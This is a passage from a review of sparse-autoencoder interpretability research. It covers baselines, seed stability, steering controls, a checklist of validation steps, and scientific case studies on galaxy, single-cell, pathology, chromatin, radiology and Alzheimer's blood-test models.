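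| Test | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU SAE) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Label score (BatchTopK SAE) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Probe on the single best feature (BatchTopK SAE) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK SAE) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

A probe predicts a property, such as the topic of a news story, from a single feature. Causal editing changes one fact and is meant to leave others unchanged. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

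The results in the middle column look worse for SAEs than they are, because the "nearly fixed" directions can still learn a lot. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and even the closest of the SAE's 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to any given target. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point can raise its similarity to the target to 0.6. Fully fixed directions are a fairer baseline. They did clearly worse than fully trained SAEs at reconstruction and causal editing, but just as well on the probing test, probably because with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

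A high label score also doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model, and on a copy with random weights. Features from the random copy could still get high label scores, probably because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. A feature that is active for one particular word is then easy to label even if the network computes nothing from that word.

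Trained SAEs match human categories much better than random directions do on some tests. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2, an image encoder, and compared the features with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. For each feature, they found the smallest category that contained every kind of object it responded to, then measured what share of that category the feature covered. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 covered more than 99% of their category, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. A feature that responds to only one kind of object scores 100% automatically, but one late layer alone had 90 features that completely covered a larger group, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. These random directions were probably an easier baseline to beat than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, in which SAEs still learned when to activate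 each direction.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

Random passages are an easy test of a feature's description, because almost any description of a cooking feature will exclude a passage about tax law. Near misses are a harder test. Liao and colleagues' feature for rice was most active on a shelf with a background similar in colour to rice. Photographs of black rice and of rice-coloured walls would show whether the feature responds to the food or the colour.

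Tigges and colleagues tested their labels for neurons in a Qwen language model in three ways. A judge given only the label could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The label also helped their system write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Finally, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the label. This undid 73% of the damage to the model's predictions that such a replacement could undo. The last result is the most informative, because an incorrect label would be unlikely to produce it.

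A label based on what activates a feature can miss what the feature does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely both in text about who wrote one of the Gospels and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An existing automatically generated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention "John".

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether neuron labels also hold for unusual text, such as gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone, a baseline that few studies use.

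### Ablation and steering with random controls

If ablating a feature changes the output, the feature had some effect, but removing almost anything can do damage. In Kim and colleagues' test on film genres, masking the pairs with the highest interaction scores did only slightly more damage than masking random pairs, so the scores would have looked much more convincing without that control.

The control also has to be as active as the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues compared two groups of features, one active about 2.4 times as often as the other, so they removed four times as many features from the less active group. A small effect is harder to interpret because a near-duplicate may have taken over the removed feature's role.

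*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows why steering experiments need a control that uses a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. One input to the foundation model, AION-1, is a detection map, which marks the pixels that a sky survey's software assigned to each object. When Kendiukhov shifted this map by 25 pixels and left the galaxy's picture unchanged, the median brightness estimate fell from 6.71 to 1.55 nanomaggies.

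Kendiukhov then tried to repair the estimate by steering. The simplest steering vector is a difference in means: the average activation with the correct map minus the average with the shifted map. The measure of success is

recovery = (steered estimate − damaged estimate) / (original estimate − damaged estimate)

If steering raised the estimate from 1.55 to 4.13, recovery would be 2.58 / 5.16 = 50%.

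In the first experiment, this vector recovered 46%, compared with 5% for a random vector of equal length. At twice the strength, it recovered 89%, but the random vector recovered 66%. Large enough changes to the activations raised the estimate whatever their direction, so the 89% is weaker evidence than the 46%. Kendiukhov had chosen in advance to report the result at the lower strength.

### Fifteen dictionaries for one model

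Kendiukhov next tested whether an SAE could provide a better steering vector, using 15 BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same AION-1 layer. Each SAE had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 directions and an average of 16, 32 or 64 active features (K). For K = 32, Kendiukhov trained each size with three random seeds, which set the random choices in training, including the initial directions.

For each SAE, Kendiukhov took the features whose activation differed most between the correct and shifted maps and combined their directions into one vector. Kendiukhov then scaled all the vectors to the same length and tested them on the same 192 galaxies, which the SAEs hadn't trained on. The table gives all 15 results. Its values for unexplained variance and active features are from seed 0.

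| Directions | K | Unexplained variance | Features ever active | Recovery, seed 0 | Recovery, seed 1 | Recovery, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 16 | 6.5% | 93.7% | 38.7% | – | – |
| 2,048 | 32 | 4.9% | 99.9% | 62.8% | 63.9% | 45.5% |
| 2,048 | 64 | 3.9% | 100% | 63.0% | – | – |
| 8,192 | 16 | 5.2% | 51.6% | 37.4% | – | – |
| 8,192 | 32 | 3.2% | 89.0% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 34.2% |
| 8,192 | 64 | 2.3% | 99.1% | 53.5% | – | – |
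| 32,768 | 16 | 6.7% | 10.5% | 74.7% | – | – |
| 32,768 | 32 | 4.8% | 26.6% | 54.2% | 69.7% | 52.2% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 5.6% | 52.4% | 36.4% | – | – |

This experiment used a different strength scale from the first. A random vector recovered 13.4% and the difference in means recovered 64.3%. Kendiukhov also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which the activations vary most. PCA recovered 68.1% with 16 components, 72.4% with 32 and 73.4% with 64.

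All 15 SAEs did better than the random vector, so their features contained relevant information. But 13 did worse than the difference in means, which takes one subtraction to compute. Only the SAE with 32,768 directions and K = 16 outperformed PCA with the same number of components. The median SAE recovered 52.2%.

Changing only the seed moved recovery by up to 18.4 percentage points, more than the gap of about 12 points between the median SAE and the difference in means. With 32,768 directions and K = 32, a researcher who trained only one SAE would have concluded that SAEs beat the difference in means if they used seed 1, and the opposite if they used seed 2. The seed doesn't explain everything, though, since the SAEs with 8,192 directions and K = 32 did poorly with every seed.

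Reconstruction quality did not help pick a good SAE. The SAE with the lowest error recovered 53.5%, and the one with the highest error recovered the most, even though only about a tenth of its features were ever active. Across all 15, higher error correlated weakly with better recovery (about 0.33), which could easily be chance in so small a sample. These SAEs explained 93–98% of the variance, so the problem that Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data also seems to affect SAEs that reconstruct their inputs much better.

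These results show that an SAE can contain features that look right and still be a worse tool for control than a method that takes much less computation. They don't show that the features are unreal. Kendiukhov chose features by how much their activation changed, without measuring the effect of each, and tested only one layer and one kind of damage. The effect of shifting the map also varied between galaxies. After accounting for the average direction, capturing 90% of the remaining variation took 22 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and a few features may miss much of that variation. Some of the difference between seeds also comes from the training hardware, which doesn't give exactly the same result each time.

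### Simple methods in other tasks

SAE features have a mixed record in classification too. Olson and colleagues trained one linear classifier on DINOv2's embeddings and another on SAE features extracted from them. The SAE features raised accuracy from 83.2% to 83.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and from 58.2% to 61.8% on a set of deliberately difficult photographs. They lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the objects. With an older encoder, ResNet, they lowered accuracy on every dataset. Peirone and colleagues mention other researchers who question whether SAE features work well with scarce, noisy or unfamiliar data, and whether they outperform simple baselines.

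If a classifier does equally well with SAE features and raw embeddings, the SAE has lost little useful information, but that alone doesn't show that each feature has a meaning. A fair comparison has to give the SAE and the simple method the same number of inputs and the same labelled examples.

### Stability across seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues made the most thorough study of how much dictionaries depend on the seed. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer with the same data in the same order, changing only the initial values. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if any direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Its stability is

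stability = (number of other SAEs in which it reappears) / 95

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). In the comparison of matched groups described earlier, removing stable features hurt reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to details of spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

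An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Suppose a model represents an object's colour as a position on a colour wheel. One SAE might learn directions for red, green and blue, while another learns yellow, cyan and magenta. Each direction is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match, but both dictionaries describe the same wheel. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable features in GPT-2 differed between SAEs but as a group occupied much the same part of the activation space. In such cases the region is a finding about the model, while the individual directions and their labels depend on the seed.

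The type of SAE matters as well.

| SAE | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

For TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improved reconstruction but made the dictionary less stable. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues improved stability more by pooling features from several SAEs, keeping the ones that reappeared most often and briefly retraining the resulting dictionary, which explained nearly as much variance.

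Stability also distinguished the trained GPT-2 from its random copy, which label scores had not done reliably. Few features in the random network were stable. This makes stability one of the more useful checks, but it can be misleading if the runs aren't independent. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one design, the archetypal SAE, to starting every run from the same initial values.

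Some matches between seeds also occur by chance, especially in small networks, where random directions are often close together. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, therefore compares each match with one between two random dictionaries of the same size. It also checks whether matched features are active on the same inputs, because features with similar directions may have different activations.

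Even a stable feature can have the wrong label or no effect on the output. An SAE may also find the same quirk of the training data every time, and we can detect this only by using different data.

### Replication on independent data

A scanner's mark like the one in the ten-patient example could also mislead someone studying an SAE. SAEs trained from every seed might learn a feature that seems to respond to abnormal tissue but really responds to the mark, and ablating that feature might change the diagnosis. Testing the feature on images from a second hospital could reveal the mistake.

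Testing on held-out data can miss a problem that affects the whole sample. Kendiukhov's galaxy catalogue lists objects by their position in the sky, and an early analysis used only the first rows, which all came from one small patch. A probe for redshift (a measure of a galaxy's distance) explained 48% of the variance in that sample and 91% in a random sample from the whole catalogue. Testing on more galaxies from the same patch would not have revealed the problem. The steering results on AION-1 still need a test on another survey.

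Researchers can also fool themselves by adjusting an analysis until it works, and few studies of SAE features guard against this as thoroughly as *PhysSAE*. The team wrote its predictions, pass marks and scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped fingerprint of that code. It then trained networks on equations it hadn't used during development and scored the results automatically.

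### Features for finding unknown concepts

The difference in means needs two groups of examples, so it can only find a direction for something a researcher already has in mind. Kendiukhov could use it because the experiment compared correct maps with shifted ones. An SAE needs no labels, and its supporters argue that this makes it useful for discovering features, even if other methods are better for controlling a model.

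Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs could rediscover concepts that people had already labelled. They trained an SAE on the image encoder DINOv3's activations for ImageNet photographs, then looked for features that matched the object labels in a different dataset, ADE20K. For 26% of object classes, at least one SAE feature was a reasonably good match, compared with 8% for PCA and for a related method, SemiNMF, and 3% for k-means clustering. K-means did slightly better than the SAE on a measure of how pure each feature's strongest activations were.

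The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because it had 16,384 features and PCA had 256 components. But k-means also had 16,384 clusters, so the number of candidates can't fully explain the result.

In another test, Beattie and colleagues looked for features that separate subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that mimic one another. They took each feature's strongest activation in each photograph and calculated

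selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the probability that a random butterfly of one subspecies has a higher value than a random butterfly of the other. If P is 0.95, selectivity is 0.9. Several of the highest-ranked features corresponded to wing markings that experts already use to tell the subspecies apart. Beattie and colleagues leave the discovery of unknown traits to future work, so this is evidence that the method can rank useful candidates, but not yet that it finds anything new.

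A false candidate does less harm in discovery than in control, because a biologist can check it against more butterflies. But testing many features creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the dead salmon study. If a test wrongly accepts one useless feature in a thousand, a search through 16,384 useless features will produce about 16 false discoveries. Researchers therefore need to correct for the number of features they searched and confirm the candidates that pass on new specimens.

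### If neurons are readable, are dictionaries needed?

The late-2026 argument for using neurons changes the evidence needed for dictionary features. A neuron is part of the model, so it has no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on the seed of a second network. Researchers have to test the label and effect of both neurons and SAE features, but for an SAE feature they also have to show that the direction is part of the model and not an artifact of the SAE.

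Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that many neurons seem muddled because they start responding to related inputs during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

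Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's contribution to the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that knowledge can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

Tigges and colleagues reported that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost little accuracy when it kept only the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons. inneratom-ai points out that this figure omits a block that processes every token, and that including it raises the share to about 18%. The neurons belong to specialised sub-networks, and a router chooses which sub-networks process each token. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their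 apparent selectivity may therefore come from sorting the inputs. Nobody had yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, so even a perfect set of labels would leave a lot to summarise. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

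The main consequence for learned dictionaries is a stricter baseline, the model's own neurons. An SAE should make the model easier to understand, predict or control than its neurons do, by enough to justify the added error. Arora and colleagues found that SAEs had no advantage in sparsity, and in LLaVA-Next, Rajaram and colleagues found SAE features only slightly easier to interpret than neurons. But most of the evidence for neurons comes from language models processing text, which leaves open whether neurons are a good way to follow a concept across images and words.

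### A minimum set of checks

Claiming that a model uses a feature requires all of the following checks. The fifth is optional if the feature is offered only as a lead for further research.

1. Before looking at the test data, write down the expected result, the strength of any intervention and what would count as failure.
2. Train at least three SAEs from different initial values. Report every result, and compare matches between features with matches between random dictionaries.
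3. Repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, and on an SAE with fixed random directions.
4. Test the label on new inputs, including near misses and unusual cases, and report how many features the search covered.
5. Ablate the feature and steer with it. Compare the ablation with removing random features that are equally active, and the steering with random vectors of equal length.
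6. Compare the SAE with the model's own neurons where it has them, with PCA, and with a difference in means or a linear probe where labels exist.
7. Repeat the main result on data from another source, such as a different hospital, laboratory or telescope.

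## What have scientists learned from the features inside their models?

Scientists can use the features inside a model in three ways. They can rediscover known science when a feature matches something experts already recognise, such as a fish's fin. They can audit the model by finding out what it distinguishes and where it is likely to fail. They can also form a new hypothesis when a feature points to a pattern nobody has tested.

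Recovering a fin shows that the method can find real structure, though it teaches biologists nothing about fish. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single Cell Models* argues that biology suits these methods because researchers can compare a feature with known facts about cells, whereas those who study language models often have no outside reference.

Most of the evidence comes from models with one type of input.

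| Model | Input | Multimodal? | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, applied to fish and butterflies | Photographs | No | Recovery |
| Zoobot and a masked autoencoder | Galaxy images | No | Recovery |
| Borzoi | DNA sequence | No | Recovery |
| Geneformer and scGPT | Gene activity in single cells | No | Recovery |
| Eight pathology models | Images of stained tissue | No | Recovery and audit |
| EpiBERT | DNA sequence and how accessible the DNA is | Yes | Audit |
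| MAIRA-2 | Chest X-rays and text | Yes | Audit |
| Pleiades | DNA sequence with chemical marks | Borderline | Hypothesis |

### Fins, DNA patterns and dust lanes

In one case, SAEs recovered the wing markings that distinguish *Heliconius* butterflies. Beattie and colleagues also tested SAEs on FishVista, a collection of fish photographs with labelled body parts. Without using the labels, the SAEs learned features that located parts such as the head and the dorsal fin. Each feature has an activation for every image patch, so a biologist could use it as a measurement as well as a label.

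Beattie and colleagues cite similar work on a model of microscope images of cells. A related method found features in that model for cell types and for genetic changes researchers had made to the cells.

Models that read only DNA give similar results. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applied SAEs to Borzoi, which predicts gene activity and related measurements from DNA sequence. Some features matched short DNA patterns that known proteins bind to. Others matched transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves within the genome.

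In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) studied two models of galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. One, Zoobot, learned from labels by Galaxy Zoo volunteers, who answer a series of questions about each galaxy's shape. The other, a masked autoencoder, learned without labels by filling in the hidden 90% of each image.

Wu and Walmsley used a Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct each embedding from its first 64 features alone, from its first 128, and so on. This favors general concepts in the early features and details in the later ones. The design can help even when reconstruction is poor. On ADE20K's everyday scenes, Beattie and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE left 70% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% for an ordinary SAE, but it matched 41% of object classes, while the ordinary SAE matched 26%.

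Wu and Walmsley matched each galaxy feature to the Galaxy Zoo label it correlated with most strongly. The table gives the average of these correlations for the most active SAE features and for the PCA components that explain the most variance.

| Features compared | Zoobot, PCA | Zoobot, SAE | Masked autoencoder, PCA | Masked autoencoder, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.455 | 0.589 |
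| Top 64 | 0.176 | 0.296 | 0.434 | 0.523 |

Zoobot's first five PCA components matched the labels better than its SAE features did, but the later components matched them poorly. Anyone who wants only the main differences between galaxies could therefore use PCA, while an SAE offers more features worth examining.

The masked autoencoder's high correlations are less impressive than they look because its features were mainly active on imaging artefacts, such as saturated stars, which Galaxy Zoo also labels. An astronomer who judged the features by correlation alone would have picked the model with more features for these artefacts.

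Some of Zoobot's SAE features matched none of the Galaxy Zoo questions. One responded to dust lanes in disc galaxies seen from the side, and another to elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Astronomers have long known about dust lanes, so the first feature recovered existing knowledge, but knowledge that the labels leave out. Wu and Walmsley hope that the same approach will find rare types of galaxy among the billions that Euclid and the Roman telescope will photograph.

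### Genes that are active together

Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of two such models, producing atlases of 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they overlapped with known groups of genes more than chance would predict. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one group. One feature in Geneformer's first layer, for example, responded most to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division.

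The study also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features match none of the axes found by singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA. This is weaker evidence for SAEs than the figure suggests, because the comparison used only 50 axes for the 4,608 features in each layer. Few features could have matched an axis, whatever the model had learned.

Ablation gave better evidence that the labels mean something. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-labelled Geneformer features one at a time and compared the effect on genes in the labelled group with the effect on other genes. The median effect was 2.36 times as large for the labelled group. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, essentially no difference. But the scGPT test gave every gene the same activity level because the real values were no longer available, which probably weakened the test.

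Genes in the same group are often active together, so a model can learn these groups from correlations. Gene regulation is harder to learn because it has a direction. A transcription factor is a protein that binds to DNA and switches other genes on or off. Two genes may be active together because one controls the other, or because a third gene controls both.

Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's features represent gene regulation, using data from experiments that had suppressed one gene at a time. If they do, suppressing a transcription factor should change features for the genes it controls. Of 100 suppressed genes, 92 changed at least one feature. But the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors among them (6%), below the study's 30% criterion for success.

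These SAEs had been trained on a single laboratory cell line, K562, which might have limited them. Adding immune, kidney and lung cells to the training data raised the result only to 5 of 48 factors, with five gained and three lost. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not the SAEs.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test could have missed some regulation. Suppressing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which left few to compare with the gene's known targets, and the database of those targets is incomplete. The study also used only one SAE design.

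Attention weights also seem to be a poor guide to cause and effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that simple properties of single genes, such as their average activity, predicted the effects of suppressing genes better than the attention between pairs of genes did. A drug developer who wants to predict the effects of blocking a gene should therefore not assume that these features or attention weights show which genes affect which others.

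Some features may reflect how the cell was measured rather than the cell itself, much like the artefacts in the galaxy images. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found such technical signals as well as biological ones in Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation.

### Checking image features against gene activity

A model's features can be tested against a type of data the model never received. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues did this in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (November 2026) for models that read only images of stained tissue. They used 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, each with an image and a map of gene activity that recorded the position of each detected RNA molecule.

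The BioScore method divides each image into patches 120 micrometres across. It trains an SAE on a model's patch embeddings and clusters the features into 3,000 groups, so that larger models don't have more chances to match. It then looks for groups that match each of 52 cell identities. An identity is a kind of cell, such as antibody-producing plasma cells, that biologists recognise by a set of marker genes.

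For each identity, BioScore picks the group with the highest quality:

quality = ρ − 3U

Here ρ is the correlation across the patches between the group's activation and the marker genes' activity. The impurity U measures how much the group also follows other identities, beyond what their shared locations explain.

In a made-up example, a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells. Plasma cells and B cells often occur in the same places, with a correlation of 0.5. A group that followed only plasma cells would then have a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with B cells. If the actual correlation is 0.4, the excess is 0.1. With no other identities to consider, the quality is 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

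Vilars and colleagues compared eight pathology models, which scored between 0.299 and 0.371, with three models trained on everyday images, which scored between 0.214 and 0.232. The results for single identities are more useful for an audit because they suggest which cells a model may miss.

| Cell identity | Result |
|---|---|
| Hormone-producing cells of the pancreas | Average correlation of 0.57 for pathology models and 0.09 for everyday-image models |
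| Stem-like cancer cells | 0.54 and 0.18 |
| T cells, fat cells and ovarian cancer cells | Both kinds of model follow them well |
| Mast cells and three other immune identities | Neither kind follows them (0.02–0.04 for pathology models) |

Vilars and colleagues suggest that many immune cells are too small and scattered to have much influence on a patch's embedding.

A missing feature doesn't prove that the information is missing. Probes trained to predict the gene maps from the same embeddings followed the cells more closely than the feature groups did. For T cells and B cells, the probes also showed a clear advantage for pathology models that the feature groups did not show. The probes ranked the 11 models in much the same order as BioScore, but they needed labels and at least two sections per identity, so they could test only 27 of the 52 identities.

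Vilars and colleagues trained five SAEs per model with different seeds, and the everyday-image models came last every time, which makes the comparison between the two kinds of model trustworthy. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because BioScore picks the best of 3,000 groups on the same sections it uses for scoring. The benchmark also can't score some common cells, such as fibroblasts, because the gene maps lack their main markers. Because the benchmark doesn't ablate the features, it can't show whether a model would use them in a diagnosis.

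### Auditing a model of DNA and chromatin

EpiBERT is a multimodal model that reads a DNA sequence together with data on chromatin, the packaging of DNA and proteins inside a cell. Where the packaging is loose, other proteins can reach the DNA and switch genes on. ATAC-seq, a laboratory method, measures how accessible each stretch of DNA is.

*A multi-modal transformer for cell type-agnostic regulatory predictions* (Javed, 2025) describes EpiBERT, a model that learned to predict hidden parts of the accessibility data. After further training, it could also predict gene activity about as accurately as Enformer, a model that reads only the sequence. Unlike Enformer, it could make predictions for cell types outside its training data.

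*What Does a Chromatin Foundation Model Know About a Petri Dish?* explains that models like EpiBERT learn mostly from cell lines, which grow in laboratory dishes, but scientists use these models to study living bodies. If EpiBERT represents the two differently, its predictions for one may not hold for the other. To audit EpiBERT for this possible weakness, the researchers trained SAEs on its layers and compared cell lines with blood, liver and lymph samples taken directly from the body.

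They ranked features by a context divergence score, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* describes as a contrastive t-statistic. In general, a t-statistic has this form:

t = (average activation in tissue − average activation in cell lines) / (standard error of the difference)

If the averages are 0.8 and 0.5 and the standard error is 0.05, t is 6, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With a standard error of 0.2, t is only 1.5.

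After a correction for the number of features tested, 57 features in an early layer and 215 in a late one differed significantly between the two contexts. These counts show that EpiBERT distinguishes the two contexts, but not by how much, because even a tiny difference gives a large t-statistic when there is enough data.

The DNA sequence at a given place in the genome is almost the same in every cell, so features that separate one context from another must depend on the accessibility data, either alone or combined with the sequence. A t-statistic can't distinguish between these two possibilities, because that requires changing one input while keeping the other fixed.

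*Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports two interventions. Ablating the selected features had an effect with a Cohen's d of 1.79. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call values above 0.8 large. If both groups of values follow a bell curve, a d of 1.79 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the features affect EpiBERT's output, but d doesn't measure how large the change is in biological terms, because even a small change gives a large d when the standard deviation is small.

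The second intervention, steering, closed 11.2% of the gap between the predictions for the two contexts. If EpiBERT predicted an activity of 6 for a gene in a cell line and 10 in tissue, closing that much of the gap would move the first prediction to about 6.45. The effect was 4.5 times that of random steering, which would move the prediction only to about 6.1, so the direction carries information about context. The researchers present steering as a path towards using EpiBERT safely on different tissues, but this result is only a start because nearly 89% of the gap remains.

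The researchers also checked the features against known biology. Features for each tissue tended to be active where the DNA contained binding patterns for the transcription factors that define that tissue.

| Tissue | Matching transcription factors |
|---|---|
| Liver | HNF4A and FOXA2 |
| Blood | SPI1 and RUNX1 |
| Lymph | EBF1 and PAX5 |

These matches make it unlikely that the features are noise. But they mainly show that EpiBERT distinguishes liver from blood, whereas the audit was about laboratory cells and living tissue. A liver cell line can depend on the same factors as a liver. Laboratories may also process cell lines and tissue samples differently, which could produce some of the 215 features. Repeating the analysis on samples from other laboratories would help rule this out.

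### Auditing a radiology model

MAIRA-2, another multimodal model, writes the findings section of a radiology report from chest X-rays, notes on the current examination and the patient's previous report. Its design resembles LLaVA's, and it represents each X-ray with 1,369 visual tokens. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2's middle layer.

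GPT-4o described nearly every feature, and a language model tested the descriptions in the usual way on new examples. Only 288 descriptions (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. The best ones covered subjects such as chest tubes, calcified or twisted arteries, and the use of the word "however" to introduce a possible problem.

These figures probably understate how much of MAIRA-2 people could interpret. Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text because they did not trust it to read X-rays, so it could describe a visual feature only if the text mentioned what the feature responded to. They also included only the last visual token of each X-ray in the SAE's training data. With at most three X-rays and about 220 kept tokens per case, nearly all the training data came from text positions. The study therefore shows more about how MAIRA-2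 represents reports than about how it represents images.

Bouzid and colleagues then steered MAIRA-2 with some of the most interpretable features and used another language model to compare its reports before and after steering. A successful intervention would change only the intended subject. Even the best feature achieved this in 11.3% of reports. Across all features, about 35% of reports didn't change at all, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones.

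In one successful case, researchers steered a model using a feature for describing findings without comparing them to earlier images. This removed every comparison from a report without changing the medical findings.

Another feature responded to statements that someone had reported the findings by telephone. A model that has only X-rays and notes is likely to invent such statements, which developers would like to prevent. But steering towards the feature almost never affected these statements, and it changed more than half of the reports in other ways. In one case it added a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) that the original report had ruled out.

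Some results only look like failures. Steering can't add a mention of fluid around the lungs to a report that already has one, and any more detailed version of a vague report looks very different from the original. Even so, a hospital could not safely use these features to correct reports. Bouzid and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training controlled language models far better than almost any steering method did.

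### From a blood test to fragment length

The best-known attempt to get a new hypothesis from a model's features concerns Alzheimer's disease and uses Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente. According to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the largest version has 7 billion parameters, and its training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens. These represent DNA letters and methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Pleiades is a borderline case of a multimodal model because it reads both kinds of information as a single sequence.

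Blood contains short fragments of DNA from dead cells. Prima Mente added a classifier to Pleiades that combines many of these fragments into one prediction of whether a person has Alzheimer's. The training group was 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of them with a diagnosis. The trade publication GEN reported an 89% success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when protein measurements were added.

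Prima Mente wanted to know which signal the classifier was using. According to Goodfire, an interpretability company, there were too many possible signals to test in the laboratory, and Prima Mente had to narrow them down before it could seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, analyzed an Alzheimer's classifier. Probes on the last layer could recover both a DNA fragment's methylation and its length, so the classifier could have used either or both. Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

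Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate because earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on it. There was also a biological reason to take the length of DNA fragments seriously. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it when the cell dies. The stretch around one spool is 147 letters long, or 167 with the linking piece. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours.

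Goodfire also plotted Pleiades' embeddings and found that fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. It interprets bends in the curve as lengths to which Pleiades devotes extra capacity. This interpretation is less convincing because the analysis contradicts itself, reporting in one passage that the curve bends least at 167 letters and in another that it bends most there.

### A simple classifier

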